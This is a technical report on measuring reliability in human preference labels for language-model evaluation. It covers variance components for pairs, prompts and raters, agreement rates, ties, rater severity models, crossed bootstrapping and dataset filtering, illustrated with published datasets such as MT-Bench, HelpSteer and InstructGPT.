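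The logistic model fixes the residual variance at π²/3 ≈ 3.29 instead of estimating it, because the labels contain no information about the absolute size of the errors. Doubling every leaning and every momentary error would leave all the labels unchanged. Suppose the fitted variances are 2.00 for pairs and 0.30 for raters. The total is 2.00 + 0.30 + 3.29 = 5.59, and the latent shares are 36% for pairs, 5% for raters and 59% for the residual. To find the pair component on the observed scale, the analyst computes the universe score that the model implies for each value of u and averages the squared scores. With β = 0, this comes to about 0.26.

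*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare AI agents. When each rater labels a pair only once, stable tastes for particular pairs become part of the fixed residual variance of 3.29, which shrinks the fitted pair variance. In the illustrative probit case, tastes (2.11) and errors (1) would combine into a single error term of 3.11. Rescaling that term to 1 would give a fitted pair variance of 6.07/3.11 = 1.95 instead of 6.07. The pair share of variance is 0.66 either way, so shares are safer to compare between datasets than fitted variances.

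A linear mixed model treats the labels as ordinary numbers, so its components are already on the observed scale and need no conversion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits linear models with crossed random effects by restricted maximum likelihood, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated mean. In one of its analyses, differences between test questions were the largest component, and their share of the variance was nearly the same (71.4%) when re-estimated with a logistic model.

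Where analysis of variance would produce a negative number, these models usually return exactly zero. Six of the 18 models that *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fitted to seven readers' choices between short stories estimated the pair variance as zero. An estimate of zero means that zero fits the data best, but substantially larger values may fit nearly as well. A Bayesian analysis shows this by reporting a range of plausible variances. Significance tests also need an adjustment, because zero is the smallest possible variance. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the correct reference distribution for testing one variance, which amounts to halving the usual p-value.

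### Agreement rates with two or three raters per pair

With random coding, a simpler method is to count matching labels. In the table above, each pair has six possible comparisons between two raters. Across the six pairs, the raters match in 6, 3, 6, 2, 3 and 2 comparisons, or 22 of 36 in total. Inter-rater agreement is therefore 0.61, and the pair component is 2 × 22/36 − 1 = 0.22.

The analysis of variance gave 0.29 because it did not use two facts that random coding guarantees. The rater component is zero, so the column sum of squares belongs in the residual, whose mean square becomes (1.33 + 12.67)/18 = 0.78. The true mean label is also zero, so the pair sum of squares has six degrees of freedom instead of five, and its mean square is 10/6 = 1.67. The estimate is then (1.67 − 0.78)/4 = 0.22, as before.

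A one-way model, which has no rater term, can be too simple for numerical ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fitted a one-way model to ratings of dialogues, then a crossed model to allow for annotators who use the scale differently. Random coding removes this reason for including a rater term.

Counting matches requires at least two raters per pair, so pairs with a single label are left out. The raters can be different people for each pair. With two raters, *a* is the share of pairs on which they match. With three, a unanimous pair has three matches out of three and a split pair has one out of three. If 595 of 1,000 pairs are unanimous, *a* is 0.595 + 0.405/3 = 0.73.

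Collecting extra labels only for disputed pairs can bias estimates of agreement. Suppose two raters label each of 1,000 pairs and agree on 730, and the developer asks a third rater to break the 270 ties. Each of those 270 pairs now has three comparisons between labels, one of which is a match. Pooling all the comparisons gives an agreement rate of (730 + 270)/(730 + 810) = 0.65, which is too low because each disputed pair counts three times. Averaging pair by pair gives (730 + 270/3)/1,000 = 0.82, which is too high because every tie-break creates a match. The corresponding pair components are 0.30 and 0.64. The developer should compute agreement from the first two labels only, which gives 0.73 and the correct pair component of 0.46.

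In a small sample, raters can also appear to agree by chance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) argues that a variance share means little unless readers know what the same estimator returns when the effect is absent. If every rater chose labels by tossing a coin, the 36 comparisons of matching labels in the table would be uncorrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimated pair component would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√36 = 0.17, so the table's 0.22 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the average expected from coin tossing. For 1,000 pairs with three raters each, the standard deviation would be 1/√3,000 = 0.02.

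### Faults in the choice and assignment of raters

Labelling more pairs does not make up for having few raters. Suppose a developer wants to know how much raters differ in their liking for system A, and seven raters have labelled so many pairs that each person's tendency is known exactly. If these tendencies are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the rater variance still runs from 0.42 to 4.8 times the estimate. For an estimate of 0.30, the interval is about 0.12 to 1.45.

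A small group of raters is also unlikely to represent the population of interest. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used three annotators, all psychology students in Poland, who saw the questionnaire items in the same order. If annotators tire or change their standards during a session, a shared order makes this happen on the same items for everyone, which raises their agreement for a reason unrelated to the items. Giving each rater a different order avoids this.

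Differences between raters are also hard to separate from differences between pairs when the raters have no pairs in common. If one group labels the first batch and another labels the second, and system A wins 70% of the first but 50% of the second, the developer cannot tell whether the groups or the batches differ. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, therefore recommend overlap between raters as well as several ratings per output, for example from three to five people. A chain of overlaps is enough to connect the data. For example, rater 1 can share some pairs with rater 2, who shares others with rater 3.

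Sending each pair to only one group of annotators can bias the agreement rate, even under random coding. Suppose the population is half engineers and half writers, and two people agree on 80% of pairs if they belong to the same group but on 60% if they don't. Two randomly drawn people agree on 70% of pairs, so the pair component is 0.40. If the developer sends each pair to only one group, the labels show only the 80% agreement within groups, and the estimate is 0.60.

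Developers often have good reasons to assign raters this way, such as sending code to programmers, but the estimate then describes only programmers. The estimate is harder to interpret when raters pick their own tasks, because they may skip difficult pairs, so that only the easy ones collect enough labels to enter the calculation. A developer can avoid these problems by randomly assigning raters to a random subset of pairs and running the rest of the project as usual.

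### Resampling pairs and resampling raters

Many published intervals treat every label as independent, although labels from the same rater or on the same pair tend to be alike. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives formulas for the effect of this assumption. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the dataset with replacement many times and measuring how much a result varies. The naive bootstrap draws individual labels, while Owen's version draws a new set of rows (raters) and a new set of columns (pairs) and keeps the labels where they cross. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if one rater is drawn twice and one pair three times, the label they share counts six times.

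The difference can be calculated for the invented components from the coding by system, which were 0.37 for pairs (including prompts), 0.02 for raters and 0.52 for everything else. Assume that ten raters each label the same 200 pairs, with one pair per prompt, and that the developer wants the margin of error for system A's win rate of 65%. Owen's formulas and the ordinary variance of a mean give these results:

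| What the bootstrap draws | Variance of the mean label | 95% margin for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 0.91/2,000 = 0.0005 | ±2.1 points |
| Pairs only | (0.37 + 0.52/10)/200 = 0.0021 | ±4.5 points |
| Raters only | (0.02 + 0.52/200)/10 = 0.0023 | ±4.7 points |
| Pairs and raters | (12 × 0.37 + 202 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.52)/2,000 = 0.0050 | ±6.9 points |
| True value | 0.37/200 + 0.02/10 + 0.52/2,000 = 0.0041 | ±6.3 points |

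Drawing only pairs shows how the win rate would vary if the same ten people judged new pairs, while drawing only raters shows how it would vary if new people judged the same 200 pairs. A developer who wants to generalize to new people and new pairs needs to draw both. Differences between raters account for only 2% of the label variance here, but they contribute about half of the uncertainty because there are only ten raters. With ten raters, the margin would not fall below ±4.4 points even if the number of pairs were unlimited.

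Resampling both factors slightly overstates the uncertainty. Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. The excess is twice the naive variance. Subtracting it gives the true value in this example, but in real data the result can be negative. The excess matters more when each pair has few labels. With two per pair, the method doubles the contribution from pairs, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) calculates that it triples the variance when the residual is the only source of variance.

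When bootstrapping raters to estimate an agreement rate, the analyst also has to leave out comparisons between copies of the same rater. A bootstrap sample can contain the same rater twice, and the two copies always agree with each other. With ten raters, this affects a tenth of the comparisons, so an agreement rate of 0.73 rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.76.

In published data, many apparent findings have disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between raters. In the story study, ten of 18 preference rates differed significantly from 50% when the analysis resampled story pairs, but only five did when it resampled readers, the same number as in the mixed model. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a larger effect in 13,036 ratings of how offensive online comments are. They first repeated an earlier analysis of whether annotators' age, gender, race and education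 predict their ratings. That analysis had a random intercept for each comment but none for each annotator, and many of the characteristics were significant. Adding annotator intercepts barely changed the estimated effects but more than tripled their standard errors, and none of the characteristics remained significant. The ratings came from only 262 annotators, so they provided at most 262 examples of how age or race relates to judgment.

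Intervals that ignore differences between raters also become less trustworthy as a dataset grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Arena, which three AI judges scored using five versions of the instructions. A naive 95% interval from a single judge and version had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and versions only 78% of the time. More comparisons made the interval narrower, but it still reflected only that one judge's scores. The same would happen with a small panel of people.

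### Correcting for severe and lenient raters

Variance components measure how much raters differ, but they do not correct any individual's labels. Testing organizations often use the many-facet Rasch model for this purpose. It estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of each piece of work. For two neighbouring scores on a rating scale, such as 4 and 5, the formula is

log[P(higher score) / P(lower score)] = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold.

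If a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5, a rater with a severity of 1 chooses the 5 over the 4 only 27% of the time. A score's threshold is how hard it is to move up to that score, and it can differ between raters. Widely spread thresholds indicate a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale. For yes-or-no ratings, the formula has the same structure as the logistic mixed model, with severity in place of the rater intercept.

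Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from OpenAI's 2020 research on summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, using a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several kinds of language model, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale for many sources.

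Before the correction, the language model with the highest average score was T5, which had learned from example summaries, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. One of these two models had received many of its scores from severe raters, including rater 10.

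This result is less certain than the change in ranking suggests, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their work as a proof of concept. Many summaries had scores from only one rater, and the researchers could not estimate a joint model of all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model for each source. Severity and quality have no natural zero point, so comparisons between sources are valid only if the separate models use the same one. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) show how to set a common zero point in *Rating the Raters*. They took hate speech scores for online comments from a model fitted to ratings from 11,143 human annotators, then held those scores fixed while estimating the severity of AI raters.

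The standard model also makes the strong assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays constant, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. Newer versions let consistency differ between raters and let severity change over the course of the work.

Preference labels need no correction for a rater's severity or a criterion's difficulty, because each lowers both responses' scores equally and so cancels in the choice. A habit of keeping to the middle of the scale also doesn't change which response the rater picks. It would change the strength of a graded preference, such as a mark on Anthropic's eight-point scale, but not its direction. All this requires the same person to judge both responses. If a developer makes preference labels by comparing a severe rater's score for A with a lenient rater's score for B, the difference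 in severity remains in the label.

Other rater effects still influence the comparison. A bias toward the first response, long answers or one system's style adds to only one response's score. A rater who is severe only about certain faults, such as spelling mistakes, penalizes the response that contains them. Developers can add a term for each such effect to the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, they can include a position bias for each rater if the order of the responses varies.

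Differences in consistency do not cancel either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that multiply the difference in reward by a reliability β for each rater, so that P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). When A's reward is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time and a rater with β = 0.25 picks it 56% of the time. A rater intercept cannot detect this difference, because under random coding both raters have an average label of zero. Low agreement with other raters is not enough alone to identify an unreliable rater, because a consistent rater with unusual tastes will also agree less often.

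## How much variance comes from response pairs, prompts and raters

### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

Complete tables of preference labels are rare, but *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* has one. The researchers generated three pairs of short stories for each of 20 premises. One pair compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the other two compared GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort, with GPT-4o. Seven students of English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read all 60 pairs. They picked the better story overall and on each of five qualities, and could not call a tie.

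| Question | Raw agreement | Pair component (2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.18 |
| Emotion provocation | 54.1% | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.07 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.04 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.04 |

The conversion in the last column works because the display order varied randomly between pairs, so labels coded by position behave like randomly coded labels. But all seven readers saw each pair in the same order, so any shared position bias would inflate these components.

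Seven readers give 21 comparisons per pair and 1,260 in all. If every reader had chosen by coin toss, the estimated component would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√1,260 ≈ 0.03. The estimate for empathy is more than six standard deviations above zero. The estimate for overall preference is only 1.3 standard deviations above zero, so the readers may have had no shared view about which story was better overall.

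The researchers also computed reliability, ignoring each reader's constant lean towards one position. A single reader's reliability averaged 0.08 over the five qualities. Averaging all seven readers' judgments raised this to 0.33, with individual qualities ranging from 0.12 for narrative complexity to 0.62 for empathy. Averaging divides the error variance by seven, so a single-reader reliability of r becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/7). The five qualities exclude overall preference, for which a single-reader reliability of about 0.04 gives a seven-reader reliability of about 0.22.

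For the mixed models, the researchers coded the labels by system, with a positive label for the model trained to reason at length. They fitted 18 models, one for each question in each of the three matchups. The median variances convert to these latent shares:

| Source | Median variance | Share of latent total |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.28 | 7% |
| Reader | 0.38 | 10% |
| Residual (fixed by the logistic model) | 3.29 | 83% |

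The two medians come from different fits, so the shares describe a typical case rather than any one matchup. For overall preference, pair variance was 0.30 in the DeepSeek matchup and zero in both GPT matchups. Reader variance was larger than pair variance in 12 of the 18 fits, though seven readers are too few to estimate reader variance precisely.

One reader chose the reasoning models 37% of the time and another 80%. Random coding would count such differences as rater by pair.

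The 83% residual combines tastes for particular stories with occasion noise, because each reader judged each pair only once. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to taste. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed the choice on one of the five qualities (kappa 0.47 to 0.83). But readers answered all six questions about a pair together, so a passing mood could have influenced every answer. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. If the readers had chosen at random, they would still have been expected to agree unanimously on about one pair among 60 pairs, and would have agreed on three or more about 7% of the time.

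### Agreement in other preference datasets

Most developers publish only an agreement rate. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that two raters chose the same summary 72% of the time. Most comparisons in that dataset had one label, and the 72% comes from a shared pool that made up 10–20% of each rater's questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data. Raters in a second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

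Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers for agreement, and they agreed with the company's researchers on about 63% of choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to relabel 720 of Anthropic's response pairs, with two people per pair. The two people agreed 59% of the time when "no preference" counted as a third answer. Other figures in the paper imply that they agreed 72% of the time when both picked a response.

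The highest agreement rate comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test questions. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Two raters agreed 81% of the time on first-turn answers when neither called a tie.

| Source | Who labelled the pairs | Agreement | Pair component (2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
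| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two trained raters | 72% | 0.44 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two screened raters | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| The same | Two unscreened raters | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A researcher and a crowdworker | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Two raters, ties excluded | 81% | 0.62 |
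| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students, ties excluded | 72% | 0.45 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Two readers, forced choice | 51.9% | 0.04 |

The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes random coding, independent choices, raters from a single population, and doubly labelled pairs that are typical of the dataset. These assumptions are doubtful for several rows. For example, OpenAI's summarization raters could discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room.

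The Anthropic row compares two populations, so 2a − 1 is the average product of the two groups' universe scores. This can be lower than the pair component within either group. Crowdworkers may have agreed with one another enough to give a pair component above 0.26.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports even older agreement rates. An author and a hired rater chose the same text 44% of the time in a sentiment task and 38% in a summarization task. These rates are not in the table because they chose among four texts, so chance agreement was 25% and the formula for two responses does not apply.

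### The effect of ties

Leaving out ties raises agreement because people tend to call a tie when the responses seem about equally good. MT-Bench has 721 comparisons between two raters' first-turn votes, of which 479 involve no tie. The raters picked the same response in 81% of those 479, or 388 comparisons. With ties included, they agreed in 63% of all 721, or 454 comparisons. These published rates imply that both raters called a tie in 66 comparisons, and that only one did in the remaining 176.

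In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, two people gave identical answers on 59% of pairs, and on another 22% one chose a response while the other answered "no preference". Since 20% of all labels were "no preference", or 40 per 100 pairs, both people must have given that answer on (40 − 22)/2 = 9% of pairs.

| Two raters' answers | MT-Bench | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Same response | 54% | 50% |
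| Opposite responses | 13% | 19% |
| One tie, one choice | 24% | 22% |
| Two ties | 9% | 9% |
| Pair component, ties excluded | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Pair component, ties replaced by coin tosses | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The last row gives estimates for a forced choice in which raters who saw a tie picked at random. Comparisons involving a tie would then match half the time, so they would contribute nothing to the pair component, which is the share of identical choices minus the share of opposite ones. Raters who call a tie may lean slightly toward one response, so a real forced choice could give a higher component. Still, about a third of the pair component in both datasets depends on leaving ties out.

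*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three sources of variation: real differences in how raters interpret a task, lapses of attention, and the effect of making a rater pick one option when more than one seems reasonable. In the variance model for preference labels, such a forced pick counts as occasion noise if it changes from day to day. If the rater has a rule for these cases, such as always taking the shorter response, it counts as rater-by-pair variance.

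### The effect of filtering and rater training

NVIDIA's datasets show how much agreement can change after collection. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people compared each response pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. These graded labels record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. The published agreement statistic is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. If two sets of labels have the same mean and variance, this kappa equals their covariance divided by their variance, which is the pair component's share of the variance in the graded labels.

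| Dataset and stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 rating differences, all labels | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all labels | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, three most similar labels, widely spread pairs removed | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, overall ties also removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | 0.890 |

The first two figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which restored the labels that developers usually merge or discard. The last comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 people. These are not raw agreement rates, so 2a − 1 does not apply. But if the graded labels are roughly normal, the earlier conversion from the latent scale gives the component for direction alone. The unfiltered kappas become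 about 0.17 for MultiPref, 0.25 for HelpSteer2 and 0.33 for HelpSteer2-Preference, all lower than OpenAI's 0.44 and 0.45.

Kappa rises from 0.489 to 0.843 because the developers selected labels by how well they agree. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. If five raters recorded only which response they preferred, at least three labels would always match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement even if every rater chose at random. A six-point scale makes the effect less extreme, but the filtered kappa still measures agreement among the labels that were kept rather than among all the raters' labels.

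HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same kind of filter. Labels of +2 and −1 are three points apart, so the filter removes any pair that still has both after the selection. The only opposing labels that can remain together are +1 and −1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences from some raters predicted the direction of another rater's withheld label. Agreement was 100% when the other raters' preferences were of medium or high strength, and 3.65 points lower when they were of low strength. The paper warns that these rates depend on agreement among the remaining raters. The filter makes most of this pattern inevitable, because a label that opposes a strong preference can't remain in the data alongside it.

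Review by a vendor can have a similar effect. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), which has separate ratings for each response, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor checked every annotation at least twice. If reviewers steer labels towards a common standard, the labels are no longer independent, and part of the increase reflects agreement among reviewers.

Training changes raters' choices before any filtering. During the collection of *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about safety, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The research team had revised its criteria for harmful answers and was discussing the annotators' questions almost daily. This may have removed misunderstandings, but it also taught annotators the team's position on disputed subjects such as gun control. A pair component estimated from their labels would reflect the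 judgments of people trained in that position and could overstate agreement among ordinary users. Screening raters doesn't always increase agreement, as the InstructGPT figures show, though the screened and unscreened raters may have labelled different comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues argue that filters of this kind often discard real differences of opinion. They found substantial disagreement about direction on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Three of the researchers then classified the causes in 50 examples from each dataset:

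| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The table supports the view that raters had understandable reasons to differ, but its percentages are not shares of variance. An example could have several causes of disagreement, and the researchers inferred those causes from the responses. If two answers differed in length, a dispute about length would seem plausible even if one rater was merely inattentive.

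Some disagreement may also depend on the rating format. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people rate each response separately and, on another occasion, choose between the two. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but disagreement on a pair in one format correlated only 0.2 with disagreement on that pair in the other. They conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format. However, with only two people rating each pair, whether they disagree depends largely on chance, which would keep the correlation low even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats.

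### Closely matched responses

The responses explain much of the difference between datasets, because closely matched responses shrink the pair component even if the raters' tastes and lapses stay the same. A pair that splits raters 90 to 10 contributes 0.64 to the component, while a 60 to 40 split contributes 0.04.

OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and one a person had written. These rates give pair components of 0.30 and 0.60. On the probit model's latent scale, the variance in quality differences is 0.8 times the combined variance of taste and momentary error for the hardest comparisons, and 4.2 times for the easiest. Doubling the pair component therefore required about five times as much variance in quality. Agreement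 reached 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but those choices were not independent.

MT-Bench shows the same tendency in agreement between people and an AI judge. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and almost always when one was much stronger. The six models ranged in strength from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which helps explain why MT-Bench has the highest pair component in the table.

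The stories in the newer study were much more closely matched than those in an earlier study of the same five qualities, in which raters scored 97 stories by people and language models, many of them weak. A single rater's reliability averaged 0.24 in the earlier study and 0.08 in the newer one. Part of the drop comes from replacing a five-point scale with a choice between two stories. If the underlying judgments are normally distributed, that change alone would reduce 0.24 to about 0.15. Smaller differences in quality are a likely reason for the rest, although the raters were also different people.

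A developer who samples both responses from one current model should therefore expect a lower pair component than these older datasets had.

Responses can also be too similar for differences in taste to appear. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about responses curated to express different values. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. But when the researchers sampled sets of four responses from a language model in the ordinary way, 60–80% of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values or none that emphasized physical and economic security, so raters who saw those sets could not show a preference for the missing kind. More varied responses would let those tastes appear in the rater-by-pair component, which could lower agreement while making the dataset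 more informative about people.

### Prompts

Estimating a prompt component requires several pairs per prompt, several raters per pair and labels coded by system. Suitable datasets include the story study, which has three pairs for each premise, and MT-Bench, whose six models give 15 possible pairs for each question. Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies the five-country survey, is also suitable, with 2,582 sets of responses that each have at least ten raters.

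No published study appears to have fitted a single model with terms for prompts, pairs, raters and their interactions to choices between language-model responses. The story researchers fitted terms for pairs and readers only, so their pair variance includes any effect of the premise.

In MT-Bench, the category of a prompt accounts for roughly 3% of the variance in whether GPT-4 wins a comparison. GPT-4's win rate ranged from 49.3% on reasoning questions to 76.6% on science and engineering questions. Across all eight categories, the win rates had a mean of 64.5% and a variance of 0.0067. If a win is coded 1 and any other result 0, the total variance is 0.645 × 0.355 = 0.229, and dividing 0.0067 by this gives about 3%. Sampling error makes this figure somewhat too large, but prompts also differ within a category, which would make the full prompt share larger. The win rates may reflect AI judges'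 votes as well as people's.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, which OpenAI attributed to comparisons within a task being "very correlated". This correlation does not isolate the variance due to prompts, because pairs from one ranking also share responses and a rater.

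Studies of ratings come closer to a full decomposition. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models produced for 290 items. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors, the item × annotator interaction for 22.9%, item difficulty for 7.3% and residual noise for 32.6%. In a separate calculation that included the language models, the choice of model accounted for only 0.7% of the total.

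These shares do not carry over to preference labels, because the annotator's severity, the sentence's difficulty and the annotator's personal reaction to the sentence all cancel when one annotator compares two models' emojis for the same sentence. Only the difference between the two sets of emojis remains, and an average over sentences and annotators hardly reveals it.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) has the same problem. About nine people read and rated each of 200 responses to 100 prompts, and about nine others rated each response after hearing it. The responses came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people. A single rater's reliability was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. These figures go up if people rate both answers to an easy question highly, even though such ratings don't show which answer is better.

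Broukhim and colleagues also checked which of the two responses to each prompt had the higher average rating in each format. Readers and listeners favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. The researchers conclude that hearing a response changes preferences in ways that depend on the prompt, and a mixed model supports this. But if the rating differences between the two responses were unreliable, that would also push agreement towards 50%, even if the ratings of single responses were fairly reliable.

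Their participants also chose directly between responses, and Krippendorff's alpha for these choices was 0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio. These values don't measure agreement about the responses, because the researchers coded each choice by presentation order, which varied between participants. When two people preferred the same response, their choices often received opposite labels.

### Demographic groups

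None of these studies reports what share of preference variance the raters' demographics explain. The closest evidence is on average differences between groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Ranks can exaggerate such differences because a small change in win rate moves a model several places if its competitors are close.

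Even a large difference between groups can explain little of the variance in individual labels. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared original responses with versions edited to reduce harm, and people preferred the edited version 66.8% of the time. Participants whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely to prefer it than native English speakers. If this means that their odds were half as large, and native speakers preferred it at the overall rate of 66.8%, then the other group preferred it 50% of the time. With labels of +1 for the edited version and −1 for the original, the group averages are 0.34 and 0. If the groups are the same size, the variance between them is (0.34/2)² ≈ 0.03, or about 3% of the total. The paper found no statistically significant evidence that location, language or experience meaningfully changed the overall preference.

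Other results are similarly weak. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people in PRISM preferred less human-like responses, and that race, gender, age and familiarity with language models did not explain the preference. Maurer and colleagues also found that demographic effects on ratings of offensiveness lost their significance once the model included annotator intercepts. These analyses mostly tested average tendencies, so they could miss disagreements about particular pairs. For example, two groups with the same average could still favour different answers to a political question.

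Individual differences may be larger than group differences, but they are harder to use. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four language models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from that person's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's ratings pooled. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Stable personal tastes may account for little of the variance. Alternatively, the original ratings, about 46 per person, may have been too few for the model to learn those tastes, or people's tastes may have changed in two years.

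## Separating stable disagreement from momentary inconsistency

With one label from each rater, lasting differences of taste look the same as momentary inconsistency. Asking raters to judge the same pair again can separate the two, but a single repeat is weak evidence. A rater who would pick A on 75% of occasions gives two different answers in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of repeats, compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. A developer can pool many repeats into a self-agreement rate, s, and then calculate the stable share of the label variance as 2s − 1. The gap between judgments must be long enough for raters to forget their first answer and short enough for their tastes to stay the same.

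### Repeat judgments of response pairs

Few studies of language-model responses include such repeats. One that does is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), published in October. Its participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer came from a model with notes about the participant's life and tastes, and the other came from the same model without the notes. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. The last column applies 2s − 1 to the published rates:

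| First choice | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.17 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.48 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.36 |

The point estimate for occasion noise is 0.64 of the variance, but 75 repeats are too few for a precise estimate. If the repeats were independent, the 95% interval would be 57% to 79% for self-agreement and 0.15 to 0.57 for the stable share. They all came from ten people, which adds uncertainty. If repeats from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, for example, the interval for the stable share would widen to 0.09–0.63. The 15-point difference between slight and strong preferences is also uncertain, at only about 1.4 standard errors, though it is in the expected direction, since a momentary lapse more easily reverses a close choice.

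Ties could matter even more. Participants could answer "about the same", and anyone who switched from a preference to a tie did not prefer the same response again. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main study. If 13 of the 75 repeats were ties, only 11 were outright reversals, and replacing the ties with coin tosses would give a stable share of (51 − 11)/75 = 0.53.

The 0.36 cannot be divided into shared judgment and personal taste, because only one participant judged each pair. An inter-rater rate borrowed from another dataset doesn't solve this, because it describes different people and different pairs. With the 72% from OpenAI's summarization project, for example, the rater-by-pair component would be 2 × (0.68 − 0.72) = −0.08, but a variance cannot be negative. The evaluators in *PARIKSHA*, whose consistency was above 90%, would have a stable share above 0.80 if the same person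 judged both versions of each repeated comparison.

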